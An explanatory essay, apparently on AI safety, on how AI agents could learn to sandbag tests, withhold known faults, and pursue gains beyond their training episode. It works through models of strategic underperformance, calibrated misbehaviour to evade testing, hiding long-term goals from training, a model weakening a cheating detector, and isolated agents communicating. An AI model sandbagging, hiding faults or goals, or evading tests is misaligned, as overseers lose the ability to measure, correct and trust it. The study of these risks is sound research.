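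If more capable agents are worse aligned, the company wants to give them the lower limit. But a capable agent could raise its limit from $600 to $800 by deliberately failing the test, so every agent would fail. The company could get honest results by giving the higher limit to agents that pass, but it would then give more freedom to the agents it trusts less. Its best policy is to ignore the test and set one limit of about $708, which is $92 too low for the less capable agent and $108 too high for the more capable one.

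The relationship can also change direction. Suppose a third kind of agent is more capable than both of those in the second case, has a bias of only $100, and can prove its ability with an even harder test. The company can then raise the limit to $900 for agents that pass the harder test and keep it at $708 for the others. Bergemann and colleagues find that when agents of middling ability have the largest bias, the best policy likewise treats some groups alike but gives more freedom to agents that can prove very high ability.

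These results assume that the company knows how bias varies with ability. A real developer would probably be unsure whether its more capable models are better or worse aligned, so it would not know whether to trust the test. If more capable agents are better aligned, the company must also keep its word about the $900 limit. If it later uses the high score to justify retraining or more demanding work, the capable agent has a reason to hide its ability again. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is static and that a designer might revise its rules after seeing what agents do.

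However, the one-sided evidence removes an obstacle in Laffont and Tirole's model, where a less efficient firm could work hard for one period and pass for a better one. The regulator therefore couldn't simply pay firms to reveal their efficiency. If an agent can't fake ability, the company can reward a high score without also rewarding less able agents. The factory manager, for example, would reveal the spare capacity in the first quarter for an extra payment of more than 3, which only a productive factory could earn.

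### How far an agent lowers its score

In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026; revised October 2026), a test matters to an agent because of the permissions that follow. The paper includes a model with two dates. On the first date, the agent takes a test and can score anything up to its true ability. If it scores below its ability, it loses half the square of the shortfall. On the second date, the developer decides whether to deploy the agent, and a higher score makes deployment less likely.

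Four quantities determine how far the agent lowers its score:

- δ is the discount factor.
- B is the value of deployment to the agent.
- ω is the probability that the developer's decision takes the score into account.
- ν is how much the chance of deployment falls for each extra point of score.

Lowering the score further raises the expected value of deployment by δBων per unit, while the immediate loss per unit equals the shortfall so far. The agent therefore keeps lowering its score until the shortfall equals δBων or the score reaches zero.

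Let the agent's ability be 0.8, with δ = 0.9, B = 1 and ν = 0.4. If the developer uses the score half the time, the agent lowers its score by 0.18, to 0.62. If the developer always uses it, the agent lowers it by 0.36, to 0.44. If the developer never uses it, the agent shows its full ability and scores 0.8.

Tian distinguishes what a test can measure from how the developer uses the result. The test in the model measures performance perfectly, but performance falls when more depends on it. A comparison of two testing policies would therefore be wrong if it assumed the same performance under both.

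In this model, the shortfall is the same for every agent whose score stays above zero. A developer that knew all four quantities could add the shortfall back to each score to recover the agent's true ability. In practice, B would be hard to estimate, because the developer would have to know how much the agent gains from deployment. An agent that values deployment more would score lower and look less able.

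Bergemann and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models can hold back during training itself.

### Testing as a game

The models so far assume that the agent knows when it is taking a test. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that may not know. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the assistant never writes insecure code in a test, the company then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it wants to write insecure code once deployed.

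If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. After a clean result, the chance that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise tests and cares only about what happens in deployment behaves well in every test, so a clean result gives the company no evidence about whether the assistant is misaligned.

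Now suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real use and has no memory of earlier tasks. It has to choose one probability p of writing insecure code on any task. Assume that deployment is worth nothing to it unless it can write insecure code. It then chooses p to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000,

which is the chance of passing every test times the expected number of insecure programs afterwards. The best value of p is 1/1,001. The assistant passes with a probability of about 37% and then writes about 10 insecure programs. After a clean result, the chance that it is misaligned is still about 27%.

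Doubling the number of tests would hardly change the 37%, because the assistant would respond by misbehaving half as often. The assistant would then write only about 5 insecure programs after deployment. In this model, extra tests reduce the harm from misaligned systems without catching more of them.

The same calculation applies to hiding an ability. Suppose a developer won't release a model that shows skill at breaking into computers, and the model gains only by using that skill after release. If the model can recognise the tests, it hides the skill in all of them. Otherwise, it has to use the skill rarely enough to have a reasonable chance of passing.

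An agent may also get occasional clues about whether it is being tested. If real use often contains something that tests never do, such as a customer's payment going through, the agent can pass every test by behaving well until it sees that clue, however many tests the company adds. If the clues appear mostly in tests, a task without one is probably real, and the agent may misbehave on it. Some of those tasks will still be tests, so adding more tests can help the company catch the agent.

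The company also has to recognise the misbehavior it sees. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue its own aims in ways the evaluator can't distinguish from good behavior. In their model, a misaligned agent with this option never fully complies, because it can always choose the option without risk. A sandbagging agent often has a similar option, since a deliberate mistake on a hard question can look just like an honest one.

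## Which later gains reinforcement learning counts

An agent can learn to withhold information without working out that doing so benefits it. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it. If staying silent in week two tends to come before a large reward in week twelve, training can make silence more common, but only if the later reward is included when crediting the earlier action.

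### How training credits an action

For the action at step t, the return defined earlier is

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model directly to change how often it takes each action, the update strengthens an action in proportion to its return. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, starts from this rule.

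Suppose the coding agent has found the fault in the payments code. It stays silent with probability p and reports the fault otherwise. Training runs the project many times, works out the return that followed each choice, and adjusts the model a little after each run. If a single adjustable number in the model sets p, the average push towards silence is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (return from silence − return from reporting).

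Any reward that the agent would get whether or not it stays silent cancels out. A gain outside the sum has no effect on the update, however large it is. The push is also zero when p is zero, because training cannot reinforce a silence that the agent never tries.

Most training methods subtract an average or predicted return from the actual return. Researchers call the difference the advantage. An action then becomes more likely if it led to more reward than usual and less likely if it led to less.

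### Reporting now or saving the fault

Let reporting the fault earn 1 immediately, and let saving it earn 3 at a later step.

If the two steps belong to separate episodes, silence has a return of 0 and reporting has a return of 1, so training makes the agent report. The later reward of 3 strengthens only actions in the later episode, such as writing the late report.

If both steps belong to one episode and γ is 0.9, a reward of 3 that arrives k steps later adds 3 × 0.9ᵏ to the return from silence. This is 2.70 after one step, 1.77 after five and 1.05 after ten, but only 0.94 after eleven. Training therefore favours silence for delays of up to ten steps. The longest delay that still pays depends heavily on γ:

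| Discount factor per step | Longest delay for which saving the fault pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 109 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,098 steps |
| 1 | Any delay within the episode |

A step might be a day's work, a message or a single token (a word or part of a word). If γ is 0.99 per token, 109 steps cover only a paragraph or so, and the agent would gain nothing by keeping a fault to itself until the following week.

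Developers of language models usually avoid this kind of discounting. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), virtually all RLHF implementations set γ to 1, because the reward is a score for the whole response. As *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains, every reward before the last token is 0, so with γ at 1 the return at every step equals the final reward.

Suppose the company trains the coding agent this way, with one score at the end of the project. The score is 1 if the agent reported the fault in week two and 3 if it waited until final testing in week twelve. The length of the wait no longer matters, and the agent gets as much credit for staying silent in week two as for reporting the fault in week twelve.

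The agent's other actions in a run get the same credit as its silence about the fault. If two runs score 1 and two score 3, the average is 2, so every action in the two high-scoring runs, where the agent saved the fault for later, has an advantage of +1, and every action in the other two has an advantage of −1. A single update may strengthen a useless habit that happened to appear in the high-scoring runs. Over many runs, a habit unrelated to the score appears about equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring runs, so its credit averages out, while the credit for silence accumulates.

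### Where an episode ends

Developers can't settle which gains count just by calling something an episode. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit developers have chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span described earlier, to which the training updates are directly sensitive. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long.

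Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. A basic policy-gradient method credits each choice only with that day's reward, so the agent learns to take the 1, even though an agent that gave every day would collect far more in total. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this with simple agents in 2020.

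They also found that a different method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give, even though they had set it to ignore rewards from later days. In one set of results, three agents learned to take the 1 and two learned to give almost 90% of the time. This can happen if a method judges a choice by the average reward on the days when the agent made it. An agent that sticks with one choice for long periods receives 10 on most of the days when it gives. Giving then looks better than taking, although the 10 comes from having given the day before.

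The coding agent could learn to save faults through the same mistake. Suppose that for a period it saves one fault from each project to report in the next. On every project in that period, it earns 3 for the fault it saved last time, so projects on which it saves a fault look more rewarding than projects on which it reports one for 1. Training would then favour saving faults even if each project were formally a separate episode.

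A second round of selection can lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and learn as they go. The developers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. Even if the updates during play treat every game separately, this final choice favours an agent that gives up reward in early games to do better in the last one. A company that trains several versions of a coding agent and keeps the one with the best final project would create the same pressure. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be weaker than the updates in some cases.

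An episode can also be longer than a developer expects at very small scales. Although a language model learns to predict one token at a time, an episode can span more than one prediction. The usual design of these models lets the computation at one token help with later ones, and training rewards the model for using it that way.

A model might also acquire goals that reach past the incentivized episode, as the next section discusses.

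### Several episodes in a transcript, and several transcripts in an episode

Redwood Research uses the other definition given earlier, in which an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. A transcript, the record of one continuous exchange with the model, can contain more than one episode. For example, a company might score the coding agent's finished work and then ask the agent, in the same conversation, which faults it knows about. If the answer has its own reward, which doesn't affect the credit for the work, the conversation contains two episodes.

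Splitting the rewards affects whether the agent gains by hiding faults. Suppose the company gives the agent a reward of 2 for each fault it admits at the end. If the earlier actions shared that reward, the agent could gain by leaving faults out of its progress reports so that it had more to admit later. With separate rewards, the reward for admitting faults doesn't reinforce the earlier omissions.

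The opposite case, in which one episode contains several transcripts, is now common in training for long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long project produces more than that. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can clear its context and continue with only the instructions and its own notes, which hold its plan and the facts it has verified. The paper calls each stretch between resets an episode, but every stretch receives the reward for the final answer, so an omission before the first reset gets full credit for a gain after the last one. By Redwood Research's definition, all the stretches together form one episode.

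*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents that write a summary when the context is nearly full and then continue from it. Developers have used the method in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The work and the summaries share one final reward, and γ is 1. A second factor, λ, is slightly below 1 and reduces the credit an action gets directly from a distant outcome. The summaries divide a run into segments. If training handles each segment separately and puts the final reward at the end of every one, early actions get too much credit because the reward appears closer than it was. With λ at 0.99999 per token, an action 20,000 tokens before the end of its segment would keep 82% of the credit, but if another 40,000 tokens followed in later segments, the action should have kept only 55%. *CompactionRL* corrects for this by reducing each segment's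 credit according to how many tokens the agent wrote after it.

Other methods leave some segments out of the update altogether:

- *Traverse* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, updates the model only on the final segment. A late report of a saved fault would get credit, but the silence in an earlier segment would get none directly.
- *LexiHorizon* (2026) makes a search agent start again when an unproductive attempt grows too long, and excludes the abandoned part from training. An omission in that part is neither strengthened nor weakened.
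- Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, split a research agent into one model that decides what to investigate and another that carries out each investigation. Only the decisions receive credit, so training doesn't directly reinforce a finding that the second model leaves out of its handover notes.

Leaving a segment out doesn't guarantee that the agent's behavior there won't change. One model produces all the segments in *Traverse*, and a habit it learns in the last segment may appear in the first.

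Context resets also make it harder for an agent to withhold information. After its context is cleared, an agent can use a fault it found earlier only if it recorded the fault in its notes or summary, or finds it again. A supervisor who reads the notes could therefore discover a fault that the progress reports leave out.

### When training counts later attempts

Some developers deliberately count rewards across what would normally be separate episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let a small language model try the same task up to three times and write a reflection after each failure. Rewards from later attempts counted towards the return of earlier ones, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. For comparison, they trained the same model using ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same total number of attempts, each treated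 separately.

| Task | Success within one attempt: separate credit | Success within one attempt: shared credit | Success within three attempts: separate credit | Success within three attempts: shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

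On two of the three tasks, the model with shared credit did worse at first and much better by the third attempt. It used its early attempts to learn about the task, which is different from hiding what it already knew. But the experiment shows that changing which rewards count can make an agent give up some early success for more success later.

The attempts here stop as soon as one succeeds, so an agent that already knows the solution gains nothing by waiting. Success now is worth 1, and the same success on the next attempt is worth 0.6. The fault the coding agent could report is different because it becomes more valuable. If the three attempts were three projects, saving the fault from the first to the third would be worth 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, just above the 1 for reporting it immediately.

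In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for its improvement over the previous attempt. If its scores on three attempts are R₁, R₂ and R₃, its rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂, which add up to R₃. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 therefore receives the same total as one that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has no incentive to maximise its scores on the first two attempts. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3% over successive attempts. Ordinary discounting would restore some of the incentive to score well early. With a factor of 0.6 per attempt, the return from the start would be 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃.

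If the coding agent also expected a high first score to lead to harder work, as in the ratchet effect, rewarding it for improvement would remove much of its reason to show its ability early.

Samanta and colleagues also reward improvement, but measure it against the best result so far. Suppose their agent knows a change that would raise the quality of its work from 0.4 to 0.7. Its reward is 0.3 whether it makes the change now or later, because the discount factor γ is 1. The agent gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of losing the opportunity makes acting now better.

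### Reward for the episode or return for one action

Besides strengthening certain actions, training may give an agent a goal close to what training measured. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that seeks the highest reward for the whole episode from one that seeks the highest return for its current action. If the only reward is an undiscounted score at the end, the two behave identically, because every action's return equals that score. Both would save the fault for final testing if that raised the score.

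The action with the highest return can differ from the one that leads to the highest final score if some actions have rewards of their own. Suppose again that the final score is 1 if the agent reports the fault in week two and 3 if it saves the information for later. The company now adds 2.5 to the return of the week-two message only, if that message reports the fault. Reporting then has a return of 3.5, and silence has 3. An agent that seeks return for its current action reports the fault, while one that seeks the highest final score stays silent.

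The first kind of agent could also work against itself. A note written in week one has a return of 3 if the agent later stays silent and 1 if it reports the fault. The agent would therefore do best in week one to write itself a reminder to keep quiet about faults, even though in week two it would do best to ignore that reminder. The section "Ways to make early disclosure the better choice" discusses remedies, including giving individual actions their own reward, for instance through a supervisor's approval.

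Returns can differ from step to step without creating such conflicts. With several rewards and an ordinary discount factor γ, each step's return is that step's reward plus γ times the next step's return. Once an agent has chosen its action at one step, the later actions that maximize its current return will therefore also maximize its return when it reaches those later steps.

Some training methods also limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Once an action reaches that limit, a higher return doesn't strengthen it further in that update. A saved fault worth 300 might then reinforce silence no more than one worth 30.

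An agent that seeks reward for the episode also has to judge how long the episode is. If it believes the episode is one week of work, it has no reason to save the fault for final testing, but if it believes the company will score its whole period of use together, it may save information for much longer.

### Time limits

Training runs have to stop somewhere, and the stopping point may or may not be the end of the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training should handle the two cases differently. Many methods learn to predict the value of each situation, meaning the return an agent can expect from there on. They then credit the last step before a cut-off in one of two ways:

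- If the cut-off is a true ending, the credit is r, the reward for that step alone.
- If the task would have continued, the credit is r + γv, where v is the predicted value of the next situation. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Suppose the coding agent reaches the cut-off without having reported the fault. It can report now for a reward of 1, or stay silent and collect 3 on the next step if there is one. If training treats the cut-off as a true ending, silence is worth 0, so the agent learns to report. If training bootstraps from the predicted value of the next step, with γ at 0.9, silence is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent learns to wait. Silence is the better choice whenever the predicted value is above about 1.11.

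If every training run stops before final testing, no run contains the reward of 3, so the model has no experience from which to predict it. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and suggest starting runs from varied situations. If the company started some runs in week ten, with a saved fault already in the agent's notes, the agent could learn what saved faults are worth. Training could then reinforce silence about faults in runs that stop in week four.

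An agent that can't observe how much time is left may learn a misleading average. Suppose a third of the runs stop just after the agent chooses silence, and training treats those cut-offs as true endings. The other runs continue to the reward of 3. Silence is then worth 2/3 × 2.7 = 1.8 on average, and the agent stays silent even on the last step, where silence earns nothing. Pardo and colleagues found a similar error in a small grid world with a three-step limit, where an agent that couldn't observe the time headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time.

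A time limit that truly ends the task can also encourage an agent to wait until the final step. In the "Last Moment" problem, the agent earns nothing for staying where it is and 1 for jumping, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. With a ten-step limit, jumping on the first step yields a total of −8, on the ninth 0, and on the tenth 1. An agent that can track the time learns to stay put for nine steps and then jump.

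A coding agent would face the same choice if reporting a fault earned a reward of 1 but led to unpleasant questions every remaining week, with a penalty of 1 each week. It would report on the last day. But if the project continued indefinitely and training counted the later penalties, discounted by γ = 0.9 per week, reporting would be worth 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8 at any time, so the agent would never report.

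Pardo and colleagues saw both kinds of behavior in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When its inputs showed that a run would last 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because falling no longer reduced its reward. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The boundary between later gains that count and those that don't can move during training. *KLong* (2026) stops each run at a time limit and raises the limit in stages. For example, the limits might be two, four and six hours, and a finding from the first hour might be useful only in the fifth. If training gave no credit for anything after the cut-off, saving the finding would bring no reward until the third stage. By then the agent might rarely save anything, which would slow the change. In the formula for the push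 towards silence, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when the agent stays silent 1% of the time, compared with 0.25 when it does so half the time.

Splitting a long task into pieces creates boundaries that the training code can treat as endings. Samanta and colleagues therefore rejoin the stored pieces before they calculate any credit. In their system, later value still counts after a cleared context, a restarted model or the end of a batch of training data, and is cut off only at the true end of the research task. They show that the credit is then the same however the task is divided. The task has a limit of 20 decisions, which counts as a true ending, so their agent would gain nothing by saving a finding for use after that limit.

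## How gains after the episode can still matter

Suppose the company treats each week of the project as a separate episode. As the previous section explained, training should then teach the coding agent to report the payments fault at once, even if reporting it later would earn more. The agent may still learn to wait, for either of two reasons. Something may connect the episodes so that part of the training process favors waiting. Or the agent may have acquired a goal that extends past the episode, although training never rewarded it for later gains.

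### What connects one episode to the next

A saved fault is useful only if the agent, or another copy of it, can find the fault later. The agent's notes may survive from one week to the next. Even without notes, a fault that nobody repairs stays in the codebase, where another copy of the agent may find it again. This gives the agent an opportunity to gain later, but it doesn't make training reward the agent for waiting.

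A company that keeps training a model on its scored work during deployment may correct old scores before using them. Suppose the company discovers in June that the model left a fault out of a March report, and it lowers the March reward before the next update. Events up to June then affect how training treats the March omission. *Scheming AIs* warns that developers can accidentally extend the episode by editing past rewards. The correction penalizes the omission, but it could also teach an agent to prevent anyone from discovering what it left out.

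A company can also select among agents by their long-run results, as in Carlsmith's StarCraft example. It can select notes the same way. If it gives every agent the notes from its most successful project, advice such as "save serious faults for final testing" can spread without any change to the model. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the best one are also selecting this way, though Carlsmith thinks this selection pressure is usually weak enough to ignore.

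### Experiments with hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners give up reward now to improve their own later situation, even though their designers want them to ignore later rewards. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the rewards stay the same.

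In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But in any single round, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. With the discount factor set to 0, basic policy-gradient training almost always taught learners to defect, as in Carlsmith's version with one choice a day.

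Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though the discount factor was still 0.

One explanation for the cooperation is selection over several rounds, which lets a learner benefit from its own earlier cooperation. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so started this one in a better position. A learner that cooperates in a share x of rounds gets an average reward of (x − 1)/2 per round, which is −0.05 if it cooperates 90% of the time and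 −0.45 if it cooperates 10% of the time. Selecting on the reward from one round therefore tends to favor the learner that usually cooperates, even though it would have earned more in that round by defecting.

Two further experiments distinguished between these explanations. When a policy-gradient method replaced population-based selection as the outer process, learners cooperated only if that method counted rewards from more than one round. Q-learning had no outer selection and could learn only the link between present and past choices. It still sometimes cooperated, as the previous section described.

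A company that keeps whichever copy of its coding agent scored highest on the latest project could therefore select for saving faults for later, even though it looks at only that project's results.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner to arrive. Suppose half of the learners cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Moving them around reverses their average rewards:

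| How often the learner cooperates | Average reward if it stays | Average reward if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of rounds | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 10% of rounds | −0.45 | −0.05 |

In the experiments, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. But with only ten learners and selection after every round, up to 20% of behavior was still cooperative. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to move copies between projects so that no copy could benefit later from a fault it had withheld. This would fail if the copies valued each other's rewards.

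A prediction task gave similar results. The learner had to predict two numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary learners did not exploit this, while learners under population-based training often made a worse prediction to reduce their later errors.

Context swapping did not work well in a third experiment, which simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in topics that the system showed them, and those who liked the top article became more likely to return. The system could therefore improve its accuracy by changing its readers as well as by predicting them better. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When the researchers compared systems with the same accuracy,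 they saw this extra change only above 60%.

These learners were tiny. The one in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number and could not plan. The experiments show that selection can favor later gains even when the learner doesn't plan, but not how strong this effect is when training large language models.

### An agent in a sealed room

Developers could instead try to arrange episodes so that nothing outside them affects the rewards inside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent with this setup. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every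 remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is back in the room and the door has locked.

The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current episode only. It can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Gaining power outside the room or saving information for the next episode is therefore worthless to it.

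Some links between episodes remain despite the room. An operator can act on the agent's advice and return with the consequences, and the agent learns from its whole history. But the design ensures that the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world can change only rewards in later episodes, which the agent ignores.

The agent also has to believe that this is how its rewards work. It learns a model of the world from experience, and two models may fit that experience equally well: one in which the reward is whatever the operator types, and one in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that used the second model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the stored number. To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues penalize each model for the memory it needs to predict events during an episode. They prove that,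 with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle on models in which its influence on the outside world can't affect its current reward.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's set of possible models includes a true one. The set has to be so large that nobody could run the algorithm in practice.
- An accurate model in which outside influence affects the current reward always needs more memory than the true model. This seems plausible, because such a model has to track the outside world as well as the room, but Cohen and colleagues do not prove it.
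- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The result applies only in the long run. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The agent can still mislead the operator within an episode, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. It could also withhold an answer until the last step if that raised its total reward for the episode.

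Keeping real systems apart can be difficult. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments had communicated with one another.

### Goals that extend past the episode

An agent may value later gains even if no update or selection process ever rewarded it for them. Suppose the company trains the coding agent in one-week episodes and deletes everything at the end of each week. The agent could learn either the goal "get credit for finding faults this week" or the goal "get credit for finding faults". During training, both goals lead it to report every fault immediately, because a saved fault would disappear. If the company then puts the agent on a long project with permanent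 notes, only an agent with the second goal has a reason to save a fault for later.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals without a time limit:

- A time limit is an extra condition that training would have to teach. A model with five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether someone solves it afterwards.
- Models may not measure time as developers do. A model might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, for example, which doesn't correspond to any fixed number of hours. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that a model's goals will extend past the episode.
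- A model might begin with a collection of habits and impulses and later reflect on what it "really wants". It could conclude that it wants as much of something as possible, at any time.
- Developers may want long-term goals. A company might reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to increase profits over many years, and the model could come to care about those profits.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it makes the model give up reward in the current episode. For example, if the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the math problem within a century, it gets a low score. Reflection doesn't have to produce long-term goals either, since many thoughtful people care mostly about the near future.

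Developers can also test for a long-term goal by making the agent lose reward in training when it pursues that goal. They could offer the coding agent a reward of 1 for reporting a fault this week or 3 for reporting it next week, then train it only on this week's reward. Each time the agent chose to wait, training would make that choice less likely.

This works best before the model has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is a model in training and what that training rewards. A model that understands this may realize that choosing the 3 would lead training to change its goal. It could then choose the 1 every time in training to keep the goal and pursue it later. Training would then have nothing to correct, because the model never chooses silence.

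Carlsmith considers another way a long-term goal could arise. Suppose a model already understands its training and has a short-term goal that earns slightly less than the highest possible reward. If the goal covered a longer period, the model would have a reason to seek the highest reward now, so that it could survive training and pursue the goal afterwards. Training might lengthen the goal because that would increase the model's reward.

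But training changes a model through many small adjustments, and each one has to help. Caring about the next two hours instead of the next hour may give the model no new reason to perform well. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family. A tiny change to his brain probably wouldn't make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that many small changes could make a model care about the distant future, however, because people often misjudge what such changes can achieve, as when they claim that eyes could not have evolved.

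In 2023, Carlsmith considered a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long, varied tasks. He estimated a chance of about 25% that such a model would be performing well in training to a substantial degree because this would help it, or other AIs, gain power later. The figure is his personal judgment, and it covers a more specific outcome than having goals beyond the episode, since a model could have such goals without seeking power.

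### When the goal is reward

An agent that wants reward for its own sake might want it only for the current episode, or it might also want it for later episodes and for other copies of the same model. A model may start with the wider goal because much of its training text refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers may strengthen this tendency by training every copy to have a consistent character.

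There is weak evidence that models can act for gains that come after the current episode. Researchers asked a model they had trained to cheat on its tasks to write instructions for a system that would detect cheating. In its reasoning, the model discussed how to weaken the instructions without making this obvious, although the detector would not apply to the task it was doing. But the researchers had built this model to study cheating, so the result is little guide to how often such behavior arises in ordinary training.

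When episodes interact, training can penalize the wider goal of getting reward for other copies too. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work in the same codebase and receive separate rewards. One copy can spend time explaining the payments fault to the other, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. A copy that wants reward for both will explain the fault, but the update for that choice reflects only the loss of 1, so training discourages it. Similarly, if the developers reward a model separately for confessing to cheating, a model that hides the cheating so that later copies can use the same trick loses that reward.

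Trying to improve later rewards can also lower an agent's reward in the current episode. The agent might leave hints for its successors or try to influence the person who will score them. Even if this works, it takes time away from the current task, and a monitor may catch and penalize it.

If episodes don't interact, these penalties disappear. An agent with the wider goal can then behave exactly like one that cares only about the current episode, so training doesn't favor either. The wider goal could also survive in an agent that understands its training and hides the goal until later.

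The two goals are similar, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Training may only have to change what the model counts as itself to turn the wider goal into the narrower one, and that could be easier than teaching it to hide the wider goal. But a small change during deployment could also widen a narrow goal, for instance if notes encourage every copy to think of itself as part of a group.

Developers' tests add another form of selection. In what researchers call an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for behaving badly. A model that believes the offer and cares only about the current episode should accept, even if the developers then don't deploy it. A model that wants rewards in later episodes has a reason to refuse, because it must be deployed to get them. If developers discard the models that accept, they may keep those that hide a longer-term goal.

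One researcher weighed these arguments in 2026 and gave tentative odds for models in the near future. The odds cover only models that seek reward for its own sake:

| What the model wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, while protecting that goal from training | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without protecting that goal | 20% |

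The researcher favored the narrower goal because near-future models will probably not be very good at protecting their goals, training can probably change a model's idea of itself quite easily, and some episodes are likely to interact. These are judgments, and no experiment has measured the three probabilities. The two wider goals together still account for 45%, so the estimate only slightly favors the narrower one.

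Such goals are hard to measure. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 list from researchers at Apollo Research, describes experiments that change a model's beliefs about what its graders want and then check whether its behavior changes. These experiments can show that a model is trying to please its graders, but not whether it wants their approval for its own sake or as a means to something later. The researchers think current models mostly want it for its own sake. They suggest testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether the graders have any power over its long-term goals.

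Changing a model's beliefs can also have unexpected effects. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too highly, to see whether it would underperform to avoid this. Sometimes, however, the model concluded that the developers had already removed its abilities, and it underperformed because it thought it could no longer do well.

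### An agent with no stake in later episodes

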